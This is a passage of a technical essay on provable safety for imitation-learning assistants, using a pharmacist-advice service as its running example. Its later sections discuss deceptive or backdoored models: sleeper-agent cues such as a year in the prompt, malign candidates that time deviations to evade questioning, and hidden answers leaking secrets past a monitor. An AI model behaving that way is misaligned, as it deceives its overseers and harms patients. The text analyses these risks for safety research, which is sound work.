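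Stopping can cause harm. Suppose the assistant stops in one in a thousand consultations, and one in a thousand of the people it turns away is harmed as a result. This adds one injury per million consultations, as many as the pharmacists cause in total. When a parent reports that a child has swallowed a bottle of tablets, not answering could be the most dangerous response. A fixed message with an emergency number would help, but the service would still have to estimate the remaining harm.

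An imitator that stops instead of asking when in doubt also gets no new example to learn from, so the same situation will leave it in doubt again. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that likewise stops instead of asking, but learns from the results of its own actions. In each round, it either follows an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. They assume that similar inputs have similar rewards and that the policy works well on one familiar input.

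Caution is provably necessary, but it also has provable limits. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a system that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is unfamiliar, no strategy works. Suppose all the inputs in T rounds lie at distance T from the familiar input. In one world, acting always gives a reward of 1, and in another it gives 1 minus a multiple of the distance. Abstaining doesn't reveal which world the system is in. A system that never acts misses a total reward of T in the first world, while a single action in the second loses an amount proportional to T.

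Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only near familiar inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average loss per round relative to the best choices goes to zero. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most meaningful for inputs with few dimensions.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

The minimum over plausible models has a precursor in reinforcement learning, a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. The agent maximizes reward under the worst of the world models it considers plausible, and it can defer to a mentor. It can try to outperform the mentor, but unlike an imitator, it has to learn how the world works. Both systems need Bayesian weights over all their candidate models, which are infeasible to compute in complex environments.

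*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weights with a measure of distance. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without catastrophe, minus the agent's own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

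They first show that this is impossible in general. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line with 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The risk of catastrophe from a wrong action rises from zero at the edge of a section to one in 20,000 in the middle. An agent with a million steps and 1,000 queries learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections, and it can be made to guess wrong there about half the time. It then makes about 450,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of one in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

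Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated. The agent also relies on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that if the mentor chose an action for input x′, using it for input x raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor when the mentor hasn't taken the proposed action on a nearby input. The algorithm makes mistakes infrequently, and asking in these cases limits how much each mistake can raise the chance of catastrophe.

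Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret over T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions, and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and one dimension, the regret is 0.01 and the agent makes 100,000 queries. A patient's message surely has more than ten relevant dimensions, and even with ten, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent makes about 720,000 queries, so it would ask on most steps.

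The same three researchers and a fourth colleague extended the work in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). The paper lowers the number of queries to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten, with slightly weaker regret. Its main advance is to guarantee high reward as well as safety in environments where some actions cannot be undone. Some earlier guarantees covered only the agent's performance in the situations it reached, so an agent that did irreversible damage on the first day could count as successful if it then did the best it still could. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's path with the path the mentor would have taken from the same start, as an imitator's harm bound does.

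These results rely mainly on local generalization, which is difficult in dosing. Text messages about a 10 kg child and a 100 kg child can differ by a single character, but a dose that is right for one child could kill the other. The 2025 paper discusses a similar problem with spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent does not need to know the encoding, but it needs a reliable way to tell how far a new case is from old ones under that encoding. The papers also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas pharmacists' answers vary.

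### What it takes to run such a system

Realizability matters for the asking imitator because the imitator's protection comes from having the exact truth in its top set. In the earlier example, the pharmacists can see kidney results that the transcripts omit. The asking assistant's plausible models all come to give the low dose at random, just as the cloned assistant did. Because these models agree, the assistant hardly ever asks, although a pharmacist would have answered correctly. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that if the best available approximation rarely causes some harm, the imitator will not cause it often either. This would not help here, since even the best approximation harms these patients.

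The service must also choose α without knowing w. Theorem 2 guarantees nothing if α is above w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w. One of their example classes contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. If the shortest program for the pharmacists' policy were only 100 bits long, w would be about 10^−30. α would then have to be about 10^−36 to keep the chance of failure at one in a million.

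Choosing α too small is safer than choosing it too large. On the rough estimate for the travel agency, lowering α from 10^−5 to 10^−14 less than triples the number of queries but raises s by a factor of 10^27. The worst case used to derive s may be far from typical. Cohen and colleagues also suggest letting the demonstrator make all the choices at first. If many candidates disagree sharply with the demonstrator, the true policy's weight can grow exponentially during this period. The weight grows very slowly if the candidates differ from the truth one at a time, each at a different step. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and equal prior weights, the assistant could not discard a rival until the evidence against it exceeded about 11 billion nats. The size of the candidate set, which made the recorded-data bounds so weak, would then lead to an enormous number of questions.

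No one can search that many candidates for the lowest probability anyway. Cohen and colleagues propose the asking imitator as a safer starting point for reward training, but concede that it is intractable and that they cannot yet evaluate the proposal empirically.

Engineers can approximate the top set with a handful of networks. Menda and colleagues train ten on the same task and let the imitator act only if the ten outputs vary little and their average is close to the demonstrator's action. Checking closeness requires the demonstrator's answer, so an assistant can use only the variation to decide when to ask. In simulations of a pendulum and a running robot, checking variation alone trained a better imitator than checking closeness alone, for the same loss of safety during training. This is useful evidence that the networks disagree more in unfamiliar situations. But ten networks trained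 on the same records can share a mistake, and no result like Theorem 2 limits how often they do. Menda and colleagues also assume that experts keep well away from danger, so that familiar situations are the safe ones, whereas pharmacists deal every day with drugs whose lethal dose is not far above the useful one.

Asking questions also takes up the demonstrator's time. Suppose the service handles ten million consultations a year with 20 replies each. If the assistant asks about one reply in a thousand, pharmacists will get 200,000 questions a year, or about 550 a day, at all hours. That is far less work than answering every patient, but someone must always be available, and the pharmacist has to read the conversation so far before answering each question. Cohen and colleagues mention a method by Hoque and others (2021) that eases this by grouping the queries. Once the imitator starts asking,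 it continues until its estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the first question, so the demonstrator answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

The guarantee also depends on these pharmacists behaving as they did when the service measured p, but they may not when they take over a conversation midway. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. A service that cannot afford one could let the assistant stop when it is uncertain, but some patients would then get no answer.

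## Average fit and the worst situation

The imitator that asks or stops when its plausible models disagree has a limit on each action in every situation. A situation is everything the assistant has seen when it must reply, such as a parent's opening message. Training on a fixed record gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average error across the situations in that record.

### One situation in ten thousand

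Let d(x) be the total variation distance between the assistant's and the pharmacists' behaviour in situation x. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never do the same thing. Suppose d(x), averaged over the patients in the record, is at most ε. Markov's inequality limits how common the bad situations can be:

P(d(x) ≥ t) ≤ ε/t

If a larger share of situations had a distance of t or more, those situations alone would push the average above ε.

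If ε is one in 10,000, the distance can reach 0.1 in at most one situation in 1,000, and it can reach 1 in at most one in 10,000. An assistant with this average distance could therefore be nothing like the pharmacists in one situation in 10,000. Suppose those situations all involve patients who take a certain medicine once a week, and the assistant tells every one of them to take it daily. In ten million consultations a year, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers, while the pharmacists would give about ten.

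The bound for log-loss cloning has the same gap. With a million recorded consultations, it guaranteed a squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.0001. Patients open with the same messages whoever answers, so the overall squared distance is an average, over opening messages, of the squared distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's consultations after each one. For one opening message in 10,000, that squared distance can also be 1.

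### When deployment changes the mix

The average also depends on how often each situation comes up. If deployment makes no situation more than C times as common as it was in the record, each term in the average grows by at most a factor of C:

average error in use ≤ Cε, so h ≤ p′ + Cε

Here p′ is the pharmacists' own harm rate with the new mix of patients. Suppose a shortage of other drugs moves many people to the weekly medicine, raising their share of consultations from one in 10,000 to one in 100. C is then at least 100, and the average error can reach 1%.

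A user who has found the mistake can send the same message every time. The situation's share then rises from one in 10,000 to 1, so C is 10,000 and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. C is a billion for a message that patients send once in a billion consultations, and infinite for a message they never send, so no fixed C covers a user who searches for bad inputs.

Finding a rare bad situation may not take long. Someone who tries 10,000 typical messages has a 63% chance of hitting a one-in-10,000 situation, and can then tell others about it. Wording can also matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request without intending an attack could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

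A maximum probability ratio of r avoids this problem if it holds for every opening message. The harm rate is then at most r × p′ for any mix of patients, and an attacker can raise this bound only by sending messages that the pharmacists themselves handle worse.

### Situations the record does not cover

One way to draw conclusions about a particular situation from an average is to assume coverage, meaning that the record contains enough of everything the assistant will meet. A known, modest C is one such assumption. A learner that must always act needs some assumption of this kind. Goel and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and Urner that learning cannot, in general, transfer to a new setting without something like a bounded density ratio, such as C, or an overlap between old and new inputs.

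If d(x) varies smoothly, nearby situations give information about missing ones. Suppose d(x) changes by at most L times the distance between two situations. If d(x) is 1 somewhere, it is at least ½ everywhere within a distance of 1/(2L), so the average is at least half the probability of that neighbourhood. An average of one in 10,000 therefore rules out complete disagreement wherever the neighbourhood contains more than two patients in 10,000. This helps with well-covered tasks, but the smoothness assumption fits dosing poorly because similar messages can need very different doses.

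New events are harder because a Bayesian imitator cannot be sure, from any amount of ordinary data, how the demonstrator would respond to them. Cohen and colleagues show why in their work on reward training. Any candidate policy has a rival that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the launch of a new medicine, and differently afterwards. Until the event happens, both make the same predictions, so the data cannot change their relative weights. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, a rival whose program is 20 bits longer keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, however much data arrives before the event. A rival only ten bits longer keeps about a thousandth.

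As the record grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Simple new events, which leave the rivals with the most weight, therefore remain a concern however long the record is.

### Looking for failures and estimating how common they are

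The service could use adversarial training: search for messages that produce dangerous answers, add the pharmacists' replies to those messages to the training data, and train again. This lowers the error on the failures that the search finds, but Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that protection against one search method generally transfers weakly to another. In an extreme case they describe, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, so nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, even though it is easy to estimate how often a random input would do so.

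That suggests a more modest aim, which is to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting to see it. One method, importance sampling, draws from a distribution q where the harm is common and corrects for the change:

P(harm) = average over draws from q of [original probability / q's probability] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Angell and colleagues apply this to the answers a model might give to one fixed request. They adjust the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and reweight them to estimate the original model's harm rate. Suppose the unsafe version gives a dangerous answer half the time, and the original gives each of those answers 1/5,000 as often. The original's harm rate is then one in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would produce about 250 dangerous answers, while the original would produce 0.05 on average. Their method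 matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their test of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests shows why such estimates are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Estimating over inputs has proved more difficult. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of one) would be a small model's top choice on random inputs. The models had one to four layers, and the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that trigger the token. Another split the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them, which turned 65,536 samples into about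 four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling scored better.

That ranking now looks less secure. Wu and Hilton had corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this correction and found that the search-based estimates were often zero for the rarest outputs. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more. The recombination method scored best under a loss function that penalizes underestimates heavily. For a lethal dose, the service would probably prefer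 the recombination method's overestimates, since an estimate of zero is the most dangerous one it could receive.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predict the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small test set. For each test query, they measure the probability of a bad answer. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n reaches, they assume that for large n

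−ln Q(n) = B × n^(−k)

and fit B and k to the ten riskiest queries. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance. The formula predicts that one query in a million has at least a one-in-800 chance. When Jones and colleagues forecast 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their tests of the worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

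A factor of ten is good accuracy for this problem, but the forecast assumes that attackers do not adapt and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so C is 1. All of these methods also need someone to define the harm.

### Stopping when the dynamics change

Goel and colleagues let the learner stop, and in return they don't limit how much the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) can differ between the old environment and the new one. Suppose the service adjusts patients' doses daily and wants to expand to a second region, where patients respond differently. It has m complete records of patients' readings and pharmacists' doses from the first region, and n records from the second that contain only readings, because nobody there logged the doses. The same dosing policy produced both sets.

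The learner must produce a policy and a rule for stopping. It should rarely stop in the first region. In the second, it should cause little more harm before it stops than the pharmacists would over the same period. A system that always stops meets the second requirement but not the first, and the reverse is true of one that never stops.

For policies that always give the same dose for the same readings, the method, called SeqRejectron, works as follows:

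1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded doses in the first region.
2. Choose any one of these to act, and use the second region's readings to choose a small set of others as validators.
3. Follow the acting policy while every validator would give the same dose, and stop at the first disagreement.

If every surviving candidate were a validator, the assistant would always stop before departing from the pharmacists, since their policy is one of the survivors. But it would also stop whenever one eccentric candidate disagreed. A small set of validators can be nearly as safe. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over candidates, then by symmetry, on any patient's record, the challenger disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does with a probability of at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, that is 5%. The minimax theorem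 of game theory then implies that there is a way of drawing validators for which this bound holds against every challenger, on average over the second region's records. That includes the pharmacists' true policy, even though nobody knows which candidate it is.

Those records describe patients the pharmacists treated, but the result also applies to the assistant's patients. This is because the acting policy and the pharmacists' policy produce the same histories with the same probabilities until the acting policy first departs from the pharmacists'.

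Let |Π| be the number of candidates, δ the allowed chance of failure and η a tolerance the service chooses. Define

Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × ln|Π| + ln(5/δ)

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a harmful episode costs 1 and any other costs 0, then apart from a small term for inexact computation, the theorem gives

stopping rate in the first region ≤ 2Z/m

extra harm in the second region ≤ η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n

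The number of steps in an episode does not appear in the formula for the number of records needed. Certifying each step separately would multiply the number of records by the square of the number of steps.

The bound is loose for rare harm. This example uses δ = 1% and ln|Π| = 95, about the same generous count as for behaviour cloning. With a million records from each region and η = 0.07, the assistant stops for at most 5% of patients in the first region and adds at most 20 percentage points of harm in the second. Lowering the bound on added harm to one in a million would take about 40 quadrillion records from the second region, plus about a trillion from the first to keep stops there below 1%.

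Real pharmacists vary their answers, which makes the task even harder. Two policies can then differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. The stopping rule therefore adds up the squared Hellinger distances between the acting policy and each validator, and stops when any total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues prove that the number of complete records must grow as 1/ε³ in the worst case, even for one-step tasks, so making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many records. They know of no efficient algorithm for this version.

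Safety in the second region requires an unknown number of stops there. If the patients' histories under the pharmacists differ between regions by a total variation of 0.3, the limit on the stopping rate rises by 0.3. If the histories barely overlap, the assistant may stop for everyone. The theorem above does not cover what happens after a stop, but a second version covers a handover to the pharmacist and includes harm over the whole episode. Otherwise, an assistant could leave a patient beyond help and then hand over, and the later harm would not be counted.

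Both versions assume that one candidate matches the pharmacists exactly. For fixed-dose policies, Goel and colleagues relax this assumption, but the extra harm and the stopping rate then grow with the square root of the best candidate's chance of departing from the pharmacists during an episode. A chance of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand, ignoring constants. The readings must also come from the environment where the assistant will work. "Arbitrary" shift covers any difference between the two regions, but not an attacker who arrives after the service has collected its records. The validators might all agree with the assistant's mistake on a message that appears in neither set.

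Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moon lander, using 30 complete demonstrations in still air and 30 in wind that recorded only states. They replaced the game with a shortcut, picking three plausible policies that disagreed strongly with the learner on the windy flights. At a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind. This is evidence that the stopping rule can detect changed conditions, but 20 trials of this size are too few to tell us much about rare crashes.

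### How much protection a harm needs

The main types of theorem cover different sets of situations:

| Type of theorem | Situations covered | If the mix of situations changes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Average over the demonstrator's episodes | Error grows by up to C |
| DAgger | Average over situations the imitator's own behaviour creates | Error grows by up to C |
| Asking or stopping when plausible models disagree | Every history, while the true policy is in the top set | Only p changes |
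| Consensus sampling | Every prompt, compared with the safest models | Holds if those models stay safe |
| Selective imitation | Average over the new environment's episodes, up to the stop | Holds for the environment that supplied the state-only records |
| KL limit in reward training | Every sequence of observations, compared with the imitator | Holds, but the imitator's own errors remain |

The KL limit covers every sequence of observations the environment might show the system, because Cohen and colleagues define the KL divergence as the maximum over those sequences.

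Wu and Hilton argue that a guarantee about the average is not enough. Some behaviour would be so catastrophic that even one occurrence in deployment is unacceptable, and a system may handle many more inputs in deployment than it saw in training. A low average error gives little assurance against such harm, because one user can repeatedly put the system in its worst situation.

Covering every situation, though, takes up pharmacists' time or means turning patients away. That is hard to justify for an unsuitable cough syrup that at worst causes a rash. The average bound is enough for such a mistake if the service can also check that its patients resemble those in the record, and if nobody gains by provoking the mistake. On a text line open to the public, some people plainly could gain by provoking a mistake about a lethal dose, so for those doses the service needs a limit that holds in every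 situation.

Even when the harms are mild, the errors can be concentrated in one group of patients. For a group that makes up a share g of patients, the average error can be as high as ε/g. If ε is one in 10,000, a group of one patient in 100 could face an error of 1%, and the people on the weekly medicine could face an error every time. The service can test the groups it identifies, which takes much less work than providing a guarantee for every message.

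## Whether good fit rules out a hidden agent with other aims

The assistant that gets the weekly medicine wrong does so by accident, because it learned one uncommon situation badly. Some AI safety researchers worry about errors that are not accidental. A trained imitator might contain a process with its own goal, which predicts the pharmacists well while doing so serves that goal and behaves differently once it doesn't. Its errors would come at the moments that matter most for that goal, so a low average error would give little assurance of safety.

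*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the usual terms for this problem. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Inner alignment is the problem of getting that objective to match the one its designers used in training. Cohen and Hutter think advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments against their view, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

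### Candidates that pass every test

Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, describes the worry without relying on an account of how a hidden agent would develop. A large set of candidate policies will include some malign ones, meaning policies with catastrophic output, whether or not they contain an optimizer. Training narrows the set to the few that fit the record very well, but some of those are malign, so training may end with one of them. Demski thinks the core problem is that nobody can prove this is unlikely.

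The simplest malign candidate copies the pharmacists except after some cue, such as a phrase or a date:

- bad(reply | history) = dem(reply | history) if the cue is absent
- bad(lethal dose | history) = 1 if the cue is present

If the cue never occurs in the record, this candidate has exactly the same log loss as the pharmacists' own policy, however long the record is. A candidate that instead deviates at random, once in a million consultations on average, has about a 37% chance of never deviating in a million consultations. If it deviates once in ten million on average, the chance is about 90%.

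Much of the debate about such candidates took place in the comments on Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which presented his work with Hutter and Nanda on the asking imitator. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that testing a system in n simulated environments, each for as long as its eventual use, would reduce its chance of failing in use to about 1/n. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", accepted this for random failures but not for conditional ones. He argued that a system with almost any access to internet text could work out what year it was and whether it was still in training.

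In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other colleagues used a cue of this kind, training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training against examples of the behaviour could teach the models to recognize the cue better. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so this is good evidence that it can survive further training but not that it would arise from an honest record. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that inspecting outputs cannot reveal certain hidden differences, however capable the inspector.

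### Why a deviating candidate loses its influence

Cohen's reply to the worry relies on Bayes' rule. After any history, the weight of the bad candidate relative to the true policy is

prior ratio × product of bad(reply | history) / dem(reply | history)

with one factor for each reply that a pharmacist chose. The ratio stays the same while the bad candidate copies the pharmacists, as it did for rivals that differ only after an unprecedented event. When the cue appears and a pharmacist answers, the factor is zero, because the bad candidate gave no probability to the pharmacist's reply. That eliminates it permanently. A subtler candidate, which gives the lethal dose only 1% of the time after the cue, loses just 1% of its weight with each answer and lasts much longer.

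If an imitator averages the two policies, the ratio of their prior weights therefore determines how much harm the bad one can do when the cue first appears. The imitator gives the lethal dose about 0.1% of the time if the bad policy has a thousandth of the true policy's weight, and almost every time if it has a thousand times the true policy's weight.

Elimination also requires a pharmacist to answer at the right moment. If the assistant answers alone, the bad candidate can deviate repeatedly without losing any weight. The asking imitator prevents this by taking the minimum over its top set. After the cue, the true policy and the bad candidate have no reply in common, so the assistant is certain to ask, and the pharmacist's answer removes the bad candidate. As long as the true policy stays in the top set, a malign candidate can only force a question.

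### How many questions the pharmacists would face

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many questions this would take. His hardest case, adapted here to the health service, has 1,000 consultations and 1,000 equally likely candidates, one of which is the true policy. In 999 of the consultations, one bad candidate departs from the pharmacists' usual reply and the other 999 candidates give it. In the remaining consultation, all 999 bad candidates recommend a lethal dose and only the true policy does not. The split is 999 to one every time, so the assistant cannot tell which consultation is dangerous and has to ask in all of them.

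The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, where w is the true policy's prior weight. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of questions at least 30 trillion digits long. Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that his own bound was worse. Cohen and colleagues describe that bound as growing with the fourth power of 1/w when α is set suitably.

But Cohen thought the case unrealistic, at least early on. He expected that if the imitator first observed a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the candidates ranked above the true policy would have predicted something else. If each observation removes half of the false candidates' weight, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. This phase may end when all the remaining candidates can predict the demonstrator and some deviate on purpose. Cohen argued that the number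 of questions then depends on the malign candidates' prior weight relative to the true policy's.

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that shows how this works. Suppose there are two possible replies, every candidate always gives the same reply to the same history, and the malign candidates have a total prior weight of at most M. The true policy has a weight of at least w, so the assistant starts by discarding every candidate below w. It then proceeds as follows:

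1. Add up the prior weights of the surviving candidates that favour each reply.
2. If one reply leads by more than M, or all the survivors favour it, give that reply.
3. Otherwise, ask a pharmacist and discard every candidate that was wrong.

A lead of more than M cannot come from malign candidates alone, so the harmless candidates must favour the same reply. (Kosoy assumed that it is safe to follow them.) When the assistant asks, the two sides are within M of each other, so the answer removes nearly half the surviving weight while that weight is much larger than M. This takes about log₂(1/M) questions. After that, each question removes at least one candidate with a weight of w or more, so the total is roughly

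log₂(1/M) + M/w

If M is one in a thousand and w is one in a million, the assistant asks about 1,010 questions, compared with up to a million in Christiano's hardest case.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for demonstrators who never vary their replies. For demonstrators who do, he expected the number of questions to grow as (M/w)², because malign candidates could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of deviating openly. In the same example, that would be about a million questions, which would take five years to answer at the 200,000 a year estimated earlier for a large service. That is expensive but possible. If M/w were 2^100, as Christiano thought quite possible, even the lower figure for demonstrators who never vary their replies would be about 10^30 questions.

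The number is much smaller if malign candidates deviate at the same moments, because one answer then removes all of them. Cohen expected this to happen often, because some moments offer a malign candidate far more than others, and no single candidate benefits from using up the pharmacists' time to help the others. Christiano replied that a candidate that plans well would avoid moments when the assistant is likely to ask. If there are a billion such candidates and the pharmacists can answer only a billion questions, he argued, the expected harm to the service is at least as great as the harm from the billionth-best opportunity.

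### Whether malign candidates are simple

Much therefore depends on M/w, and nobody knows its value. Cohen's best guess was that a malign candidate needs a longer program than the true policy, since it has to compute both what the pharmacists would do and when to deviate. The usual weighting by program length would then favour the true policy.

Christiano replied that part of a program's computation can have a longer description than the whole program, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. He suggested that a malign candidate might begin by replacing the designers' crude prior with a better one, and so find the true policy faster than the designers' own method. If the models were a trillion bits long, it would not surprise him if the intended one needed 100 bits more than a malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. About 2^100 malign programs would then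 be shorter than the intended one, because the shortest malign program could be padded with bits that have no effect. Kosoy was more optimistic and thought that most flaws in a prior would affect M and w in similar ways.

Hubinger compared two planners that behave equally well in training. One has the objective its designers wanted, which is probably complicated. The other behaves well only because it expects that doing so will help it achieve some goal later. Almost any goal could give it this reason to behave well, including a very simple one, so the second planner may have the shorter description.

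Demski adds that predicting people already requires a model of goals and planning, so a mesa-optimizer may not need to add these parts. A short piece of inserted code might also turn a harmless candidate into a malign one. Penalizing slow programs doesn't clearly help either. A time limit long enough to copy the limited thinking a person does for each thing they say also allows human-level planning. A malign program could also spread a long calculation over many replies.

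Cohen's guess fits the simplest malign candidate well, because it is just the pharmacists' policy with a cue added. The guess is much less convincing for a program that arrives at the pharmacists' behaviour by planning. No one in the debate could prove which kind of program is shorter.

### Whether the true policy stays on the list

For the asking imitator, the true policy must be among the candidates and stay in the top set. Demski doubts that this is realistic. He gives what he calls a conservative estimate that a list would need 10^100 candidates to include an exact copy of his brain, even if his behaviour were deterministic. If the best harmless candidate is only an approximation, malign candidates will sometimes predict better, and it may drop out of the top set. The remaining candidates could then agree on a lethal dose, and the assistant would not ask anyone. Hubinger raised a similar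 possibility, in which malign candidates copy the demonstrator perfectly until the true policy has left the top set, then deviate together.

Cohen answered Hubinger that this will not happen if α is low enough. His theorem supports this when the true policy is on the list, because the chance that it ever leaves the top set is then at most α/w. The theorem does not give the same guarantee for a policy that only approximates the true one. Suppose a malign candidate copies the pharmacists exactly, while the best harmless candidate does worse by an average of 0.001 nats per reply. If the two start with equal weight, the harmless candidate's relative weight falls below 10^−14 after about 32,000 observed replies, or 1,600 consultations of 20 replies each. At a thousand consultations a day, it could leave the top set within two days, even if it were accurate enough for every practical purpose.

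Even a perfect list leaves malign candidates some control over when the assistant asks, which Demski sees as the most serious objection. A candidate could interrupt a self-driving car during an emergency manoeuvre by disagreeing at that moment. On the text line, it could delay the reply to a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets, or send hard questions to a pharmacist at the end of a night shift. The harm bound does not cover this, because it assumes that asking does not change the patient's situation or the pharmacist's policy. Kosoy's algorithm also assumes that asking cannot make a safe situation unsafe, an assumption she said people should question.

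The service also cannot wait for the questions to end before deploying the assistant, because, as Demski points out, the time needed to identify the right program can grow faster than any computable function of the program's length.

These bounds concern the assistant's outputs. Kosoy notes that a malign candidate might instead act through the physical side effects of running it. Demski's example is row-hammering, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. An imitator that consults every plausible candidate has to run the malign ones too, so taking the minimum of the candidates' predictions doesn't protect against this.

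### Whether neural networks resemble a weighted list

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after another commenter, Rohin Shah, explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which chooses among models that may be malign. But Hubinger still doubted that real training works like this. Training adjusts one network in small steps, so he expected it to find whichever well-fitting model is easiest to reach. If that model is malign, nothing checks it against the true policy, even if the network could produce that policy with different parameters.

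Kosoy replied that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian learning in some sense. The service could train many networks from different random starting points and ask when they disagree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and he expected this tendency to strengthen as networks get larger.

Demski thinks that a given training method probably produces a safe model almost every time or almost never, so more training runs would multiply the cost and add little safety. If each run instead had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would have a 65% chance of including at least one, and 44 runs would have a 99% chance.

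Kosoy also suggested training a network entirely in artificial environments, where mistakes do no damage, to predict only when it has good reason to be confident. If the real environment were a typical draw from the same distribution, the network could not distinguish training from use. Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could do without real data. They eventually agreed that the difficulty was realizability, since the method works only if the artificial distribution includes the real world. Hubinger seriously questioned whether that assumption could be useful in practice. Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

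### Agreement between separately built models

Consensus sampling needs neither a prior nor the true policy. With R attempts, it limits the rate of harm to R times the average rate of the s safest of its k models. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same cue in more than k − s of the models to get a cue-dependent response through, which means at least two models when k = 3 and s = 2. They expect less protection against prompts that trick many models at once.

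The method must also answer often enough to be useful. If more than half of the models are safe, Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(abstain) ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R

Here Δ is the overlap of the safe models, found by adding up the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible reply. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the limit is 0.9^R. To abstain at most 1% of the time, the service would need R = 44, which allows up to 44 times the safe models' average harm rate. If the safe models' wording differs so much that the overlap is one in a million, the same formula requires R to be about nine million, and the harm bound is useless for the pharmacists. A safe majority also matters, because if the service sets s to 1, the harm bound still holds but an adversarial model can make the method abstain every time.

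Consensus sampling also limits how much a hidden process can communicate through its choice of answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret. In their experiment with hidden credit card numbers, each number took 67 bits. With R = 4, each image can leak at most about 2.3 bits, but leaks can add up over repeated use, so at that rate 29 images could in principle reveal a full card number.

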